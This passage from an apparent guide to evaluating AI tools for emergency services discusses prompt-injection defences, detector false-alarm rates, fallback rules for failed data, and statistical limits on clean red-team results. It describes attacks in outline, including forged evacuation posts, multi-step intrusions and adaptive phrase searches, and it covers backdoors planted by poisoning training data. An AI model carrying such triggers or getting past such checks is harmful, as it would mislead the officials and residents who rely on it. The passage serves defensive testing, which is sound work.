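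*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held through 15,000 attacks used ordinary program code to check the model's answers. The attacker was trying to extract secrets, which a program can recognise exactly. A program can't recognise every false statement about a flood, but it can enforce a narrow rule, such as the one that stops a briefing from listing the care home as evacuated without confirmation.

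*Failure Analysis* describes a similar check. The status page announces that an evacuation is over only if at least two sources report it and one of them is official. This blocks an all-clear that the model invented or that someone planted on a single web page. An attacker could still defeat the check by controlling two sources and imitating an official web address. Two news sites that copied the same mistaken announcement could also defeat a rule that only counts sources. The check will sometimes delay a true all-clear, which keeps people out of their homes longer but is usually less dangerous than sending them back too soon. A warning of danger should not require a second source.

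### When false messages are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if nearly all messages are genuine. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive during a flood and 10 are false. A detector that catches 90% of false messages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would flag nine of the 10 false messages and about 100 of the 9,990 genuine ones. Only about one alert in 12 would be correct.

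The general formula, which also appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), is

share of alerts that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of messages that are false, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alerts to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. If each alert took two minutes to check, the original detector would create more than three and a half hours of work. Staff who find that most alerts are wrong may also start to dismiss them.

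The same detector is much more useful during a mass hoax. If 500 of the 10,000 messages were false, it would flag 450 of them and 95 genuine ones, so about 83% of alerts would be correct. An office cannot know how many false messages it will receive, so it should calculate the workload for both a quiet day and an attack.

Tests on more realistic data show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of a harder harmless set. A vendor that tests only on routine messages may therefore underestimate false alarms in a disaster, when many genuine messages are unusual.

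Combining detectors does not necessarily help. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were AI-generated, about 90% of alerts from a combination of detectors would be false. For a single detector, 43% would be false, because its false-alarm rate was less than a ninth as high.

### The cost of ignoring a genuine call

These numbers determine what an office can safely do with a flagged message. In the example of 10,000 messages, discarding every flagged message would stop nine false ones but also lose about 100 genuine ones. That would be worthwhile only if acting on a false message did more than 11 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one. For emergency calls, ignoring a genuine message is usually more harmful, because the caller may die, while a needless ambulance trip keeps the crew from other work.

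Human call-takers have dismissed real emergencies as pranks or accidental calls. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Detroit Boy's 911 Call Considered Prank; Mother Dies*, a six-year-old called for help after finding his mother unconscious, and the operator told him to stop playing on the phone. He called again three hours later, according to News on 6's *Dealing with bogus 911 calls*, and a crew came too late. CBS News' *Virginia man dies after his 911 call is mistaken* describes an 18-second call in which the dispatcher tried three times to get an answer, then recorded it as a pocket dial. The caller died of heart disease hours later. Both calls had features that a hoax detector might treat as suspicious, though the reports don't establish that a faster response would have saved either patient.

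Dispatch centres already have fallback rules that let staff doubt a call without ignoring it. When News on 6 visited, the centre in Tulsa, Oklahoma, was receiving 1,700 abandoned calls a month, about a third of them bogus. Staff called each number back and sent an officer if nobody answered. Grand Traverse County, Michigan, sets out a similar rule in *Accidental Calls*. When a mobile caller hangs up and doesn't answer the callback, police must check the area if the phone gave its coordinates.

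Checking everything also makes other callers wait. In 2001 the California Highway Patrol tried sending silent mobile calls to an automated system at busy times, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The system asked callers to press a number or say yes if they had an emergency, and it ended the call if they did neither after two requests. Over five weeks, the average wait for a dispatcher fell from 93 seconds to eight. Lawyers for a mobile company objected and suggested the company might sue. The system would have disconnected a caller who was too ill to speak or press a key, so a safer version would keep the call open or pass its location to an officer.

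### Fallback rules for failed data

An AI tool needs similar rules for data it can no longer trust. The simplest is to keep the last trusted value and show its age. *Failure Analysis* separates the time of the data from the time the program last updated the page, so a search that finds nothing cannot make old information look new. The tool also keeps its previous figure for the number of residents affected if the new figure is more than 50% lower and no source says the evacuation is over. This rule stops a large error but would accept 48,000 when the true number was 50,000.

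Keeping an old value is dangerous when conditions are changing quickly. In the invented flood, the bridge gauge stops at 3.7 metres, just below the evacuation level of 3.8, while the river is still rising. The fallback must include a deadline as well as a label. The officer uses the upstream gauge and sends someone to look at the bridge. If no trusted reading has arrived by 02:55 and the upstream level is still rising, the officer orders the evacuation, because 03:00 is the last safe time to start.

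The county should write this rule before the flood and name the person who can apply it. It should also decide when the tool may return to normal operation, since a gauge that sends one plausible reading after an hour of silence may fail again. For example, staff could require several readings that match the upstream gauge or a report from someone at the bridge.

The red team then tests the fallback the same way it tested the detector. It can disable the care home's phone line or block the road to the bridge, and see whether the officer still gives the order in time. It should also trigger several false alarms in one night, because a county with two available crews cannot send one to check every doubtful report.

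## What a red-team result can and cannot prove

Suppose the county in the invented flood fixes its briefing tool and attacks it again with 300 forged evacuation posts, and no briefing wrongly lists the care home as evacuated. Six bad briefings out of 20 proved before the fix that the tool could mislead the duty officer, but 300 good ones can't prove that it no longer can. They show only that these tests did not find a failure, and how strong that evidence is depends on the number of tests and on who chose them.

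### How high a failure rate a clean result allows

If a tool fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The *95% upper bound* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a tool passes all 300 trials, the county can reasonably rule out a failure rate above 1%, because a tool that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The true rate could still be as high as 1%.

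An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

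Testers can reach the lowest bounds in the table for the tool's output, which software can test unattended, but not for the officer's decision based on it.

When an attack takes several steps, the risk depends on how far a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Suppose an intruder must steal a password to the server that stores drone images and then get a forged image past a check, with a 1% chance of success at each step. If every failure sends the intruder back to the start, 100 attempts give about a 1% chance of completing both steps. If the intruder keeps the password after a failed forgery, the chance is about 26%. A county can therefore greatly reduce its risk by changing the password after every suspicious upload.

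*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case for an AI agent attempting a dangerous task, but the arithmetic also applies to a human intruder. In one example, an attack has four steps, and each step fails in all ten of its tests. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of a completed attack then stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure erases the attacker's progress, but for only 10 attempts if the attacker keeps it. Both figures assume that a real attacker never has better odds at any step than the testers had, which the tests cannot confirm.

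### What counts as a trial

The formula needs independent trials, and red teams often have fewer of those than they think. If the county's team wrote 12 basic posts and made 25 variants of each, a tool that handles one variant will probably handle its siblings. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variants in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends this correction only as a first approximation and prefers statistical models that represent the grouping directly.

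Repeating a test raises a similar problem. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that produced harmful answers, but not the share of answers that were harmful, and answers are what users receive. Similarly, replaying one flood 20 times shows how consistently a tool handles that flood, but it still tests the tool on only one flood.

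A clean result is also less informative about rare failures. A tool that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would pass 520 tests in a row 59% of the time. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by comparing how probable the result is at a given failure rate and at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean tests favour the lower one by about 14 to one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same tests favour the lower one by only 1.3 to one.

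Kaur also calculates that, at the 1% rate, a clean result from 520 tests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. A failure still proves more than a pass about whether the system can fail in a particular way, because one reproducible failure proves that it can, while no number of clean tests could prove that it can't.

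### When the attacker chooses the input

The upper bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs like the ones the team tested. Suppose a message filter fails on an odd phrase that occurs in one genuine message in a million. A team that tests 30,000 ordinary messages will probably never see the failure, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every message and make the filter fail every time.

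According to Kaur, if a failure occurs only on inputs that testers almost never try but attackers almost always send, a test that finds no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Running more trials of the same kind does not provide one.

A skilled red team searches for a phrase that makes the tool fail, using each attempt to guide the next. This makes its work more valuable, but 100 such attempts by one expert count as one trial of the search, not 100 independent trials of the tool. A second trial needs a different team that starts from scratch, without the first team's notes.

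The organisers can have teams attack a tool with a known flaw to find out how much a clean report should lower the odds of a flaw. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team reports a flaw in 90% of flawed systems and, mistakenly, in 10% of sound ones. A flawed system then gets a clean report 10% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time, so a clean report divides the odds of a flaw by nine. If the team instead reported flaws in 85% of sound systems, a clean report would divide the odds by only 1.5, even though the team would still report a flaw in 90% of flawed systems.

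Few organisations make this check, but the county already has what it needs. It can give a new team the old version of the briefing tool, without saying which version it is, and see whether the team finds the weakness that allowed the false evacuation report.

### What the tests leave out

A red team can miss failures that occur only in response to a trigger it doesn't think to try. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, discusses *backdoors*, which an attacker plants by poisoning the training data and later activates with a chosen trigger, such as a mark in an image. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The committee concluded that testing every possible trigger is not feasible, and recommended making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the system in use for a drop in performance.

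A red team can leave ordinary scenarios untested because it has no experience with them. A team that has only worked on floods, for example, may not think to test how an ice storm affects the same sensors.

A red-team test can also make a tool look more reliable than it would be in a disaster, because the team usually tests a copy that runs on a working network and serves one office. During a hurricane, dozens of counties may send data to the same vendor at once, over damaged lines. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warn that real patterns of demand can exhaust a system's resources and cause failures that spread from one component to the next. A county cannot easily arrange a test under heavy load itself, but it can ask the vendor for one.

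People are even harder to test. A rested officer watching one screen may catch an old timestamp that the same officer would miss fourteen hours into a real flood, with phones ringing. But real danger might also make people more careful, and there is little published evidence on which effect is stronger for emergency AI. A red team that tests only rested volunteers should therefore say so in its report. Running some sessions at the end of a night shift would make the test more realistic, though nobody can ethically reproduce an officer's fear that their own street is flooded.

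Results also go out of date. The National Academies committee noted that dirt on a sensor, a change in the landscape, or an update to the sensor's software can shift the data a model receives. The tool may then become less accurate even though nobody has changed the model. Testers should therefore record the test date and the versions of the model and sensor software they tested. Attackers can also change their behavior. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a clean test before approval cannot limit the harm from someone who waits until after approval to attack, although continued monitoring can reduce that harm.

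Finally, a fix may work only on the examples that prompted it, as with the improved detector of forecast attacks. The team withheld some variants from the vendor for this reason. If the vendor has seen the 300 forged posts, the 1% upper bound no longer applies, because those posts no longer represent forged posts in general.

### What studies of red teaming have found

Red teaming depends heavily on the people who plan it, and researchers have begun to study those people. Most of this research concerns chatbots that give harmful answers, so it applies to emergency tools only by analogy.

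*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how a team's instructions affect what it finds. It reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some never explained what would count as harmful.

The researchers then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version to write and refine 100 attacks on each of five models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

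| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Description of the target | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% very specific |

The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target. The four features together accounted for about 6% of the variation in their statistical model, which supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that instructions strongly shape the results. They directly varied only the type of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their apparent effect may be due to some other difference between those texts.

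Attackers given broad instructions may also have succeeded more often because they could choose easier targets. An attacker told to look for physical harm can settle for something milder than one told to obtain steps for making the poison ricin, so more successes do not necessarily mean more serious findings.

The study is more persuasive about coverage. Feffer and colleagues argue that planners decide beforehand which harms an exercise covers, so a report that finds few problems partly reflects what the testers were looking for. If a county tells its team to try prompt injection, the team probably won't notice that a gauge has stopped reporting. The county could instead give half the testers a list of faults to try and give the other half only a goal, which is to get the officer to send crews to the wrong street.

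Practitioners have noticed the same thing without an experiment. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from two American non-profit organisations, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who organise or take part in red teaming. They also observed three public events, including a large contest at the DEF CON hacker conference that gave participants 21 categories of failure to look for. One practitioner said that a list helps people get started, but that they keep returning to it even when the organisers invite them to look further.

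Most of the practitioners interviewed thought red teaming worked best just before release, after other checks were complete. One said her team did it only for major versions, because testing every minor change would cost too much and slow the work. Another objected that people who are trying to break a product do not use it as the public will. Companies rarely told outside testers what they had done about the problems the testers found. One practitioner said, "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," and regarded that as the job of a separate measurement stage.

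Singh and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and did not aim for a representative sample. They held most of the interviews in 2023, so practice may have improved since. Their report documents what experienced people worry about but does not measure how often red teams miss something.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts. They found that these practitioners tend to define risk without considering where people use a system, who those people are and how a conversation develops over several turns. A dispatch centre that bought such a collection would get many single messages and few calls in which the caller gives the vital fact only at the end.

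### The dispute over its value

The case for making red teaming a foundation of safety testing is that other tests depend on it. A performance test measures only what somebody has thought to measure. Testing the Ohio call centre's translation software on textbook sentences, for example, would have missed its failures. The National Academies committee gave red teams a similar role in the Air Force. The teams would discover likely attacks, engineers would build defences, and the regular testing programme would then check those defences. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teaming makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative AI.

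Majumdar and colleagues agree that red teaming is useful but argue that current practice wastes much of its potential. They say most teams attack a finished model and neglect the data, staff and organisations around it. They would start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continue through seven stages until the system is retired. They also warn that red teaming becomes only for show if nobody tracks the findings and checks the fixes. Singh and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance was involved in both papers, so they are not fully independent.

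One argument for model testing is that it gives clear answers. A team can run the same attack thousands of times, trace each failure to a cause and repeat the test after an update. A review of an entire organisation produces judgments that are much harder to count or repeat. A small county could not afford all seven stages, and some of what Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming is ordinary planning and risk management.

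Majumdar and colleagues' best answer is that a precise result about the wrong component is of little use. The Florida drone deployment supports this, because a test of the damage model on sharp, well-aligned images would have missed the slow connections that led a field team to shrink its map. The researchers also want to combine the wider review with model tests, which is close to CISA's advice to treat AI red teaming as part of ordinary software testing. But they offer no comparison showing that broader exercises find more failures, and they concede that coordination would be difficult, suitable tools do not yet exist, and methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

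Their criticism is convincing about where emergency services should look first, because most failures on record began outside the model. However, the laboratory attacks on forecasts and triage chatbots exposed weaknesses that a review of procedures would not have found. A county can test for both kinds of problem by running a few realistic exercises that go from sensor to decision, and many automated tests on the model alone.

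### What else a system needs before anyone relies on it

Performance tests estimate how often a tool is right in ordinary use. A red team picks difficult cases on purpose, so the failure rate it finds does not show how often the tool fails in ordinary use. For a performance test, the county needs a random sample of past calls or floods that the vendor has not seen, with correct answers from people who know the work. The sample must be large if the county wants to compare two versions of a tool. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved a 1% failure rate.

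**Formal robustness bounds** are mathematical proofs that no change below a stated size can alter an output by more than a stated amount. They cover every input within the limit, including the ones an attacker would choose, which no number of sampled tests can do. Suppose a simple model forecasts the level at the town bridge as

0.7 × upstream gauge + 0.3 × tributary gauge + a constant

The forecast gives the tributary reading a weight of 0.3 and the other reading a weight of 0.7. If neither reading is wrong by more than 0.2 metres, the errors can shift the forecast by at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.2 metres. So if the forecast is 3.5 metres, accurate readings could not have produced a forecast of 3.8. But an intruder who can change the tributary reading by two metres can move the forecast by 0.6 metres. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that neither reading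 is wrong by more than 0.2 metres.

Proofs like this get much harder as models grow, and nobody has a useful bound for a large language model that summarises reports. Text also has no natural measure of a small change, since a single "not" can reverse a message. A county can still fully test the program code around the model. The rule for listing the care home as evacuated depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether staff have confirmed it, whether a crew has, whether the confirmation is recent and whether a second source agrees. Testing all 16 combinations can prove that the program applies the rule correctly, but not that the people who confirmed the evacuation were right.

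**Monitoring** is meant to catch failures that appear after testing ends. Staff can track how old the data is, how often officers overrule the tool and how its accuracy changes from month to month. The monitor also needs testing, and the National Academies committee suggested making the AI fail on purpose to see whether the monitor detects the failure. Errors take longer to find when nobody learns the right answer, as when the software wrongly marks a call as routine and the caller never rings back.

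Staged deployment limits the harm the tool can do while the county learns how it performs. The tool might first run where no one acts on its output, then serve one district, and only later contribute to evacuation decisions. New Orleans applied a similar limit when it restricted its AI call-taker to calls from near known crashes. Before each stage, the county should practise switching the tool off and returning to the previous version or to paper. However, disasters are rare. If a river floods badly one year in ten, a one-year trial has a 90% chance of missing the conditions that matter most, so the county still needs replays and exercises.

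A written safety argument, often called a safety case, connects this evidence to a particular decision. It states a claim precisely enough for someone to dispute it. The county might claim that if one data feed fails, or an outsider falsifies one, the officer will still have adequate grounds to order the evacuation by 03:00. The replayed floods support the part about failed feeds, the red team's searches support the part about falsified ones, and the exercises show whether officers act on the grounds they receive. None of this evidence covers two feeds failing at once, so the claim must not cover that case unless the county tests it too.

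For each red-team result, the argument should give the number of trials, what the team counted as a trial, the number of failures and the upper bound, as Kaur recommends. It should also include the team's instructions, because without them a reader cannot tell what the team did not look for.

The amount of evidence required should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards approving an unsafe system as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% strongly enough to approve the system, and 9,204 to favour 0.05% over 0.1%.

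The argument should also include the conditions under which it stops being valid. The tool would go back for testing after a new version of the model, a new data feed or a real failure that testers had not predicted. Someone has to be responsible for that decision, and they need the authority to withdraw the tool in the middle of a storm season and a fallback that staff have already practised.
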